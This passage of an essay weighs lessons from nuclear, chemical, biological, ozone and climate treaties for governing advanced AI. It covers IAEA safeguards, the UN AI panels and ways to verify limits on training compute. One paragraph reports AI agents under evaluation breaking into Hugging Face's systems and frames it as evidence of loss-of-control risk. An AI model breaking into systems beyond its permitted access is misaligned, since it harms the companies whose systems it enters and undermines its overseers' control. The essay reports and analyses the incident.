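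American officials were also too sure of their lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Many officials expected the American monopoly on the bomb to last longer than the four years it did. Their confidence put the United States in the position of the state in the earlier illustration that refuses to sign because it is 90% sure of winning. A government that leads in AI could also overestimate its lead.

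### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* (2026) describes it as much weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed. The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons, but the countries keep their own mines and plants.

By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this mutual vulnerability made a treaty possible. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites their argument in a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

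Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes the bargain in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). States that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to share the technology. The other signatories promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA safeguards. In return, they got help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise, with no deadline, that the nuclear states would "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament.

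In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. About 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Nobody knows how much of the difference is due to the treaty. Kennedy may have been too pessimistic, since bombs are expensive and many governments never wanted one. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection. Exporting countries also agreed to restrict sales of sensitive equipment. But the treaty probably helped, because a government that could check on its neighbour had less reason to start its own programme.

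The nuclear states did much less to keep their promise to pursue disarmament. The world had just under 40,000 nuclear warheads when they signed the NPT and about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Today it has about 12,000. Most of that reduction came from the end of the Cold War and separate agreements between Washington and Moscow.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards are mainly a form of bookkeeping:

1. A state declares its nuclear material to the IAEA and supplies the design of each plant that handles it.
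2. Inspectors compare the design with the actual building and choose the points where they will measure what enters and leaves.
3. The operator records every movement of material, and the state reports these records to the IAEA.
4. Inspectors visit to compare the records with the material. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and take samples. Between visits they rely on cameras and tamper-evident seals.
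5. If they cannot resolve a discrepancy, the agency's director general informs its Board of Governors, which represents 35 countries. The board can report the state to the Security Council.

The basic calculation is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 590 kg. The material unaccounted for is 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 590 = 10 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly the amount from which a country could make a bomb, so the missing 10 kg could be enough for one. It could also be a measurement error, since a 1% error in measuring 8,000 kg would be 80 kg. In a plant this large, inspectors cannot tell from the books alone whether someone has stolen enough for a bomb, which is one reason they also need the cameras and seals.

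The IAEA cannot punish anyone. It supplies information to its members and the Security Council, and the council decides whether to impose sanctions or authorise force (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

### Iraq, North Korea, South Africa and Iran

Iraq joined the NPT and let inspectors visit the material it had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that it had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in undeclared buildings at a site inspectors had regularly visited. Earlier inspections had found no discrepancy because they checked only the declared material. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement under which states disclose more and inspectors can visit more places and look for traces of undeclared work.

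Iraq also shows that a clean inspection result may not protect a country from invasion. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but the United States and its allies invaded that month. American search teams later found no such programme.

Inspectors did catch North Korea cheating. In 1992 it declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. The IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times and probably had more plutonium than it declared. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 until 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

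Detection therefore deters cheating only if other states are likely enough to respond effectively. The earlier illustration assumed that a state caught cheating always ended up with nothing, so restraint was at least as good as cheating if the chance of detection was at least 70%. Now suppose that inspectors detect cheating with probability p and other states respond effectively with probability q. The expected value of cheating is then 10(1 − pq), and restraint is at least as good only if pq is at least 0.7. If other states respond effectively only half the time, even certain detection would not deter cheating.

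South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. Its president, F. W. de Klerk, revealed this in 1993, and inspectors checked years of production records against the remaining uranium and found no sign that the country had hidden any. Inspectors can verify even a complicated nuclear history when a government opens its records. But the NPT did not make South Africa disarm. The threat from Soviet-backed forces in the region had receded, and the white minority government was preparing to give up power.

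An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors confirmed violations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its programme and accept extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. Wasil and colleagues write that, according to IAEA reports, Iran was still complying when the United States left the deal in 2018. Washington reimposed sanctions, and Iran gradually stopped complying. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Washington and Tehran had settled into "a frozen war of rival blockades".

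Inspections worked in Iran while the nuclear deal lasted. Critics complained that the deal left out missiles and Iran's role in regional conflicts, and that Iran might still cheat in secret. These were reasons to want a better agreement, but the US withdrawal in 2018 led to the loss of limits that inspectors had been able to check. An AI treaty would be just as vulnerable if its most powerful party could leave with few consequences.

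### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. They may not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty's inspections.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their weapons, their former weapons factories and the civilian plants that handle listed chemicals. The treaty lists chemicals according to how useful they are for weapons and for ordinary industry. Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no other use, is controlled most strictly, while plants that use common industrial ingredients get lighter checks. OPCW inspectors routinely visit declared plants, including private ones, and watch members destroy their weapons.

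A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse, although it may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the suspicion. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No government used this power in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

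The Chemical Weapons Convention has eliminated a larger declared arsenal of weapons of mass destruction than any other treaty. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it held by Russia and the United States. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both well after the final deadline of 2012. Inspectors verified the destruction in both countries.

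The great powers could give up nerve gas because they had several substitutes, including nuclear weapons. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) says there is no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. It is harder to think of a substitute for superintelligence.

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But inspectors could only supervise the destruction of what Syria had declared. The government kept using chemical weapons, including sarin and chlorine. Chlorine is not on the convention's lists because it has many ordinary uses, such as treating water, but the convention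 still bans using it as a weapon.

In 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, used its Security Council veto to end a joint UN and OPCW inquiry that had blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack. OPCW investigators continued separately and also blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. In 2021 the convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, which was a mild penalty for gassing civilians. Rebels overthrew the government in December 2024, and its successor let inspectors return to look for any remaining chemical weapons.

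### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. Members share information voluntarily and are supposed to settle suspicions by consulting each other. They can also complain to the Security Council, where five of them have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not demand access to the site. Defectors revealed the scale of the programme from 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that it existed in 1992.

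Even inspectors might have missed the Soviet biological weapons program. A government can grow a dangerous stock of bacteria from a tiny sample within weeks, so it does not need to keep a large arsenal that might be discovered. The same tanks and expertise can also produce vaccines. Still, the Soviet government would have had to hide large facilities from regular visitors, which is harder than hiding them from satellites.

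Members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and factories, open them to visits and accept investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the measures would not catch determined cheats but would expose secrets about biodefence and commercial drug research. The talks collapsed. Concern that other countries would learn too much was also behind Stalin's objection to inspectors in 1946 and the disputes that held up a nuclear test ban.

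The American argument had some merit, since weak inspections can give false reassurance. But chemical companies had similar secrets, and their governments still found a way to let inspectors in. The alternative to an imperfect protocol was no inspections at all, and members have not agreed on any since.

### After New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two countries exchanged data on their forces and could inspect each other's bases. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, but neither could properly check that the other was doing so.

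The treaty expired in February 2026. For the first time in decades, no bilateral treaty limited the two countries' strategic arsenals. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In August, after those six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that there was no dialogue.

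President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep respecting the treaty's central limits while Russia and the United States negotiated a new agreement. Trump rejected the offer, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. Daryl Kimball, who describes these events in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), blames Trump for squandering the chance. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

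Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons for the first time as a group in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and did not commit to reducing their arsenals (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Kimball points out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

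He wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. By early December 2026, these talks had not begun. The three countries understand the danger of nuclear weapons, and two of them have counted each other's missiles for decades, yet they have no agreed limits. That is a bad sign for an AI treaty, which would depend on some of the same governments.

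### How good is the comparison with AI?

People who want to limit AI often use these treaties as models. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites both the nuclear and chemical regimes in its plan for a global pause on the largest AI training runs. Critics reply that AI is too different from a bomb for these treaties to be good models.

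One difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that bomb material is scarce and hard to make, whereas anyone with a copy of a model's weights can copy them again. Nuclear safeguards rely on inventories to detect missing plutonium. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

The chips that train and run advanced AI are a better equivalent to uranium, because only a few companies can make the best ones. Hatz cites a study by Baker, who thinks verifying limits on AI could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear limits if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods in advance. But chips emit no radiation for a detector to find. Al Ramiah and colleagues also expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power needed for a given level of AI, so any fixed limit would soon become outdated. Limits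 on plutonium don't have this problem, because the 8 kg that concerns the IAEA today will be just as dangerous in 2040.

Another difference is that governments built the first bombs, whereas private companies are building most advanced AI. A government that signs an AI treaty must make its companies comply, and those companies can lobby against the treaty. This seems manageable, because members of the Chemical Weapons Convention passed laws that opened private factories to foreign inspectors. However, drug companies' worries about protecting their secrets helped to defeat the biological weapons protocol, and AI companies have at least as many secrets to protect.

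People also disagree about the danger of AI. Hiroshima left little doubt about what an atomic bomb could do, while much of the case for limiting AI depends on forecasts. But the Baruch Plan failed even after Hiroshima, so agreement about the danger is not enough to secure a treaty. Waiting for a comparable demonstration from AI would also be risky. If a state used superintelligence to disarm its rivals in a single attack, everyone would believe in the danger, but the rivals might no longer be able to negotiate as equals.

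Zaidi and Dafoe mention a difference between nuclear weapons and AI that gets less attention than others but may be the most important. Once a country can be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack, additional bombs add little to its security, which made it easier for the superpowers to accept a ceiling. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops giving a country an advantage. If there is no such point, a state has a reason to break any limit, however high.

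Hatz accepts most of the differences but thinks the comparison is still useful. It provides concepts for analysing rivalry, helps identify approaches that are likely to fail and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. The lessons about failure seem the most valuable of these. For instance, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will reject a treaty that locks in one country's lead, which applies to software as well as to nuclear material. The successes of weapons treaties are harder to repeat with AI, because they depended on details such as the scarcity of plutonium.

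The biological convention may be a better guide to AI than the nuclear treaties. Microbes multiply, a small team can work with them in an ordinary-looking building, and the same research can cure people or kill them. The convention also has the worst record of the weapons treaties. At least for now, advanced AI is easier to control than a microbe in one respect, because training it takes enormous numbers of chips.

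### Which abuses did the treaties prevent?

These treaties mainly addressed the danger that one state would dominate others. The NPT made it harder for a government to acquire a bomb it could use to threaten its neighbours, and New START kept either superpower from openly building a much larger strategic force than the other. But the NPT also preserved the advantage of countries that already had bombs. A similar treaty for AI might stop fifty countries from developing superintelligence while leaving them at the mercy of the two that had it.

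The treaties did much less to change how governments treat their own people. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial exception, because it applies to attacks on a country's own citizens, and under it the Syrian government lost most of its declared means of carrying out such attacks. But the convention lets police use tear gas on protesters, though it forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare. In 2020, three years after Russia destroyed its declared stockpile, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Western governments blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement.

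None of the treaties addressed the risk that a small group would seize power or a company would capture a government. New START limited how many warheads the United States could deploy but not who could order their use, which the president can still do alone. Restrictions on power at home came from domestic politics. In 1946, while diplomats argued over the Baruch Plan, Congress debated whether soldiers or civilians should run the American nuclear programme, and it chose a civilian commission. According to a historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, American scientists spent far more effort on that debate than on analysing the plans for international control.

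## Can shared scientific assessment lead to binding rules?

Governments that disagree about how to handle a technology often disagree about the facts too. In a shared scientific assessment, they try to settle the facts first. They appoint a panel of experts or agree to accept the findings of an existing one. The experts review the published evidence and report what they know and how sure they are. Negotiators then work from that one account instead of each bringing their own. The panel can't oblige any government to act, but agreeing on the facts may make it easier for governments to agree on rules.

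That happened with the ozone layer. It has happened much less with the climate, although scientists have put far more work into assessing it.

### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would destroy it. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up to the ozone layer. There, ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom, and two reactions follow:

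Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can repeat the cycle. A single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it from the cycle.

In 1974 nobody had measured any ozone loss from CFCs. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays within several years, but chemical companies called the theory unproven and European governments resisted wider limits. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to cutting CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station had been thinning every spring. It had shrunk to about two-thirds of its earlier thickness, a far larger loss than anyone had predicted.

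Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and industrialised countries promised to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused the ozone hole. That same month, research aircraft flying into the hole from Chile found chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, concentrated where the ozone was missing, but the results came out just after the negotiations ended. The negotiators had relied on the 1974 theory and on an international assessment, led by NASA, of what growing CFC use would do. The treaty let governments correct their limits as the evidence improved.

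It did this through four arrangements:

1. Expert panels report at least every four years. One covers the atmosphere, another the effects on health and nature, and a third the substitutes and their costs. Many members of the third panel came from industries that used the chemicals, and they knew which uses could stop and how soon.
2. The parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list without negotiating a new treaty. They try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The change then binds every party, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.
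3. Parties may not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, or buy products such as refrigerators that contain them. A country that stayed out to keep making CFCs would have lost most of its export market.
4. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties also set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the additional cost of switching to substitutes. Donor and recipient countries have seven seats each on its executive committee, and donors have contributed more than $4 billion. China and India joined the protocol only after the parties had agreed on the fund.

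The parties used the second arrangement almost at once. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrialised countries to 1996. They have made every such change by consensus and have never needed the vote.

Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol. Production and use of the ozone-destroying chemicals it lists have fallen by about 99%. In 2022 its science panel forecast that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery is slow because some CFCs survive in the air for a century.

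At least one group of producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one gas, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, though countries were declaring almost no production. Other researchers traced about half or more of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Researchers could detect the emissions without permission to inspect Chinese factories because the gas had spread to monitoring stations abroad. Secret AI training runs can't be detected this way because they leave no such trace in the air.

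### The climate

Hundreds of scientists work without pay on each assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which was founded in 1988. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the panel's procedure in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, while the scientists remain responsible for the evidence. A government that has approved a summary line by line would find it hard to dismiss it later as foreign propaganda. But an assessment takes six or seven years, and approval has become harder as the subject has become more political.

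In 2021 the IPCC called it "unequivocal" that people have warmed the planet. Yet annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are over 60% higher than in 1990. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC.

The climate assessments have done some good. They helped justify the subsidies that made solar panels cheap, and forecasts of warming are lower than they were fifteen years ago. But agreement on the science has not produced sufficient emissions cuts, so something else must explain the success with ozone.

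Cost explains much of the difference between the ozone and climate treaties. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would eventually bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. Even if the United States had been the only country to cut CFCs, it would have gained about $1.4 trillion. This resembles the case in the earlier illustration of two rivals where restraint is worthwhile even without inspectors. By contrast, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Many economists now think climate change does far more damage than those figures imply. Even so, a country that cuts emissions pays the whole cost of doing so,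 while most of the benefit goes to others.

Companies' commercial interests mattered too. DuPont, an American firm, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It opposed regulation for years, but it was well placed to sell substitutes, and a global ban would create a market for them. Oil companies and oil-exporting states cannot switch products so easily.

| | CFCs | Greenhouse gases | Advanced AI |
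|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Available within years for most uses | Good for electricity and cars, poor for cement and flying | None for a decisive lead |
| Producers | A few chemical companies | Almost every business and household | A few developers, mostly in two countries |
| Cost of restraint | Small | Large, and early | Lost income and lost power |
| Distribution | Nearly everyone gains from a ban | Those who pay are often not those who benefit | The leader gives up most |
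| Reward for cheating | Modest profits | Cheaper energy | Possibly dominance over rivals |

Advanced AI resembles CFCs only in how few producers there are. That helps, because governments could regulate a handful of developers more easily than a billion car owners. In the other rows AI looks more like the climate, and in the last row it is worse, because a country that broke an AI agreement might be able to use the AI it built to disarm its neighbours, while a country that breaks a climate promise gets cheaper energy.

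### The AI panels

AI now has two international assessments. Bengio chairs the older one, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, he describes it as inspired by the IPCC. The assessment's second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, came out in February. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

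The writers have full control over the text, so no government can weaken it. They make no policy recommendations. They narrowed the second edition to "emerging risks", meaning those from the most capable systems, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. None of its eight sections on risk is devoted to the concentration of power.

The UN General Assembly set up the other assessment, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025, together with a forum for governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the resolution passed by consensus. But when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States demanded a vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The American delegate called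 the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China supported the panel and asked it to focus on helping countries build their own AI capacity. Ukraine said it abstained because the Russian nominee had ties to a state-owned bank.

The members serve for three years as individuals, not as delegates. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel. Two members are American and two are Chinese. The panel must publish an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and may cover only non-military AI.

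According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran, while richer countries firmly opposed giving them any influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies out, yet four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American ones. The governments could not agree on detailed working rules, so they adopted a vague resolution. The panel is therefore faster and freer than the IPCC, but governments have less reason to feel bound by findings they never approved.

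In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) stated that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. Private companies produced 91% of that year's notable models. The panel warned that this concentration could "enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability", which covers at least two of the four abuses of power.

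In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel defines AI in terms of machines that perceive, learn and act, and leaves out the people who build them. Salvaggio argues that this apparent neutrality is itself political. The criticism matters here because the political problem is about what people do with AI. It seems a little unfair to the panel as a whole, though, since its chapter on the few companies that train the best models describes who makes the decisions.

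The panel published its first short brief on 21 September. It concerned AI agents that, while under evaluation at OpenAI that summer, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident did not show that people could control more capable agents.

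Publishing within months of the event is much faster than the IPCC could manage, and AI requires that speed. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At those rates, the tasks would become three to eight times longer in the year between annual reports, and roughly 100 to 4,000 times longer in the four years between ozone assessments. But Oweke points out that short, fast briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

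The panel's limited access to evidence is a bigger weakness. Scientists could fly a research aircraft through the ozone hole without DuPont's permission, but much of the best evidence about AI is inside the companies. The panel complains that companies largely design the tests of their own systems and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. Its mandate is to synthesise existing research, so it has no right to demand a model and test it.

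The Global Dialogue, where governments are supposed to take up these findings, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists what UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced there: a child safety pledge, a network for building AI capacity, a global fund and an initiative on environmental transparency. None of these limits what a frontier developer may build. The Dialogue exists for discussion and consensus-building, and it has no treaty that governments could tighten. The separate series of summits that began at Bletchley Park does not provide binding rules either. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) finds that the series still depends on informal structures and on agendas that each host sets.

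By late 2026, governments had scientific panels on AI, as they had for ozone, but no treaty obliging them to respond to the findings. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in November that, according to AI100, a long-running study of AI, rules on AI risks are possible only if the United States and China cooperate; one of those two countries had voted against the UN panel.

### When the finding is that AI brings power

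If the United States accepted the panel and companies opened their laboratories to it, the experts could establish what the best systems can do, how quickly they are improving and who has the chips. They could test whether a model persuades voters better than a human campaigner does, or how many police officers a surveillance system replaces. But they could not settle who should have these systems. Officials who agree that the United States has 75% of computing power might still disagree about what to do. One in Washington might see a lead to protect, one in Beijing a reason to build more data centres, and one in Nairobi a reason to demand a share. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council in November that AI is fundamentally a question of power. He wants a framework with independent oversight to answer it.

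Shared facts can also make a race worse. In July 1941 a committee of British scientists, code-named MAUD, reported that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would make a bomb as powerful as 1,800 tons of TNT. They got the details wrong but were right that a bomb was feasible. The British government gave the findings to Washington, where they helped persuade President Franklin Roosevelt to begin a large programme. Soviet spies sent them to Moscow. All three governments that had this assessment went on to build the bomb.

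A scientific finding about AI could push countries to compete for the capability it describes. If experts showed that AI would soon be able to locate nearly all of a country's missile submarines, each nuclear power would have a strong reason to get that ability first. Once AI can be controlled, fear of a runaway system would no longer deter them. The ozone panels' findings could not have had this effect, because no country could use a thinner ozone layer against another.

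The UN panel can't publish that finding because its mandate excludes military AI. This restriction avoids some of the danger, but it leaves governments to rely on their own intelligence agencies, which can be badly wrong. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have well over a hundred intercontinental missiles. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed only a handful, but by then the United States was already expanding its own force. A trusted joint assessment might have slowed that race. An assessment of AI could calm governments or alarm them, depending on its findings, which nobody can know before commissioning it.

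Scientific assessment is more promising as part of a treaty that already sets limits. The ozone protocol shows how governments could keep revising a cap on AI computing power as algorithms improve, without renegotiating the treaty each time. Under an AI treaty, a standing panel could recommend a new cap every few months, which would become binding unless enough parties objected.

The voting rule would be much harder to copy. Countries accepted that others could outvote them on CFCs because the worst outcome was replacing a refrigerant a few years early. The United States and China would probably each insist on a veto over limits on AI, and then whichever was ahead could keep the cap where it suited its own laboratories. A compromise would be to tighten the cap automatically when the panel measured an agreed change, such as a halving of the computing power needed for a given capability. The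 two governments would then have to agree only once, before either knew which of them the next adjustment would hurt more.

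## Can limits on AI be verified?

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests and disagreed over how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three, and the United States wanted seven. Khrushchev thought American officials had already hinted that about three would be enough, and he was angry when they asked for more.

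The inspectors would have looked for underground tests. Other countries could usually detect an explosion in the air or under water from a distance, but an underground test mainly shakes the ground, as an earthquake does. Seismologists could often tell the two apart, because an explosion pushes outwards in all directions while an earthquake is a slip along a fault, but they sometimes couldn't when the tremor was small and distant. In those cases inspectors would have had to visit the site, and the Soviet government suspected that they would spy.

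The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not ban underground tests, the only kind for which a ban would have required intrusive inspections, and the two countries later conducted well over a thousand of them.

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, recommends this episode to anyone designing limits on AI. He points out that no seismologist had calculated that three inspections were enough or that seven were necessary. Each government picked a number according to how much doubt it would accept.

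### Three warnings from arms control

Daley's test case is a modest agreement in which the United States and China would each declare any AI training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop training. He gives three reasons why even this agreement could fail.

One obstacle to verification is that inspections that prove compliance can also reveal secrets, as with the Baruch Plan. A large AI data centre is as easy to spot as a missile silo. But a silo has only one use, whereas a data centre has many, just as a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector checking the size of a training run might also learn which buildings do intelligence work and how quickly the country could assemble more computing power.

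This warning also applies to AI, although engineers might build a device that reports only whether a run exceeded the limit. Daley calls this property "filterability". The inspected country would also need to check what the device had recorded and sent. Daley says it is still conjecture whether this would work against a hostile state.

He also warns that better monitoring can make spying easier. A rival could combine even a record of when chips were busy with satellite photographs and job advertisements to work out a laboratory's schedule. Governments would also have to worry about what future AI could infer from records they hand over today. The problem seems worse for AI than it was for the test ban, because seismic records contain little besides data on tremors. It would be worse still if both governments had controllable AI that was far better than any human analyst.

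Daley also warns that technical evidence cannot settle how much verification is enough. Setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity muffles the tremor. American scientists tried this in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966 and reduced the signal about seventyfold. Opponents of a complete test ban said such tricks made the ban unverifiable, and supporters replied that digging the cavity in secret would be very hard. Opponents of an AI treaty will have even more grounds to call it unverifiable, because the computing power needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling.

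These problems reinforce each other. A government that fears spying restricts access, which makes its rival more doubtful and leads it to demand more access. Daley wants scientists from both sides to test verification methods together before negotiations begin. An international group of seismologists did this for two decades before governments adopted a full nuclear test ban in 1996, but AI negotiators probably have less time.

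### Finding the data centres and the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that declared computing is what the developer says it is, and rule out undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. Most methods help with only one of these.

Satellites can help find hidden data centres. They need no permission from the country being observed, so *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts methods of this kind in the first of its three categories. An analyst looks for a large building with heavy cooling equipment and its own electrical substation, estimates how much power it uses and divides that by the power each chip needs. If a chip with its share of servers and cooling uses 1.4 kilowatts, a 140-megawatt site could hold 100,000 chips.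 Governments can do this now, but the method doesn't show what the chips are doing.

It also works badly for small sites. By the same estimate, 5,000 chips need only 7 megawatts, no more than many factories. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 in practice, together they perform 2 × 10^18 a second. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 operations as a possible initial ceiling for a training run, which such a site could reach in 58 days.

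Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore prefer to track the chips. Only a few companies make the best ones, and a developer can spread a training run over many buildings but still needs the chips. A registry would work in roughly this way:

1. Each country declares its AI chips and where they are.
2. Inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave.
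3. Chip factories report every new chip, and inspectors monitor the factories too.
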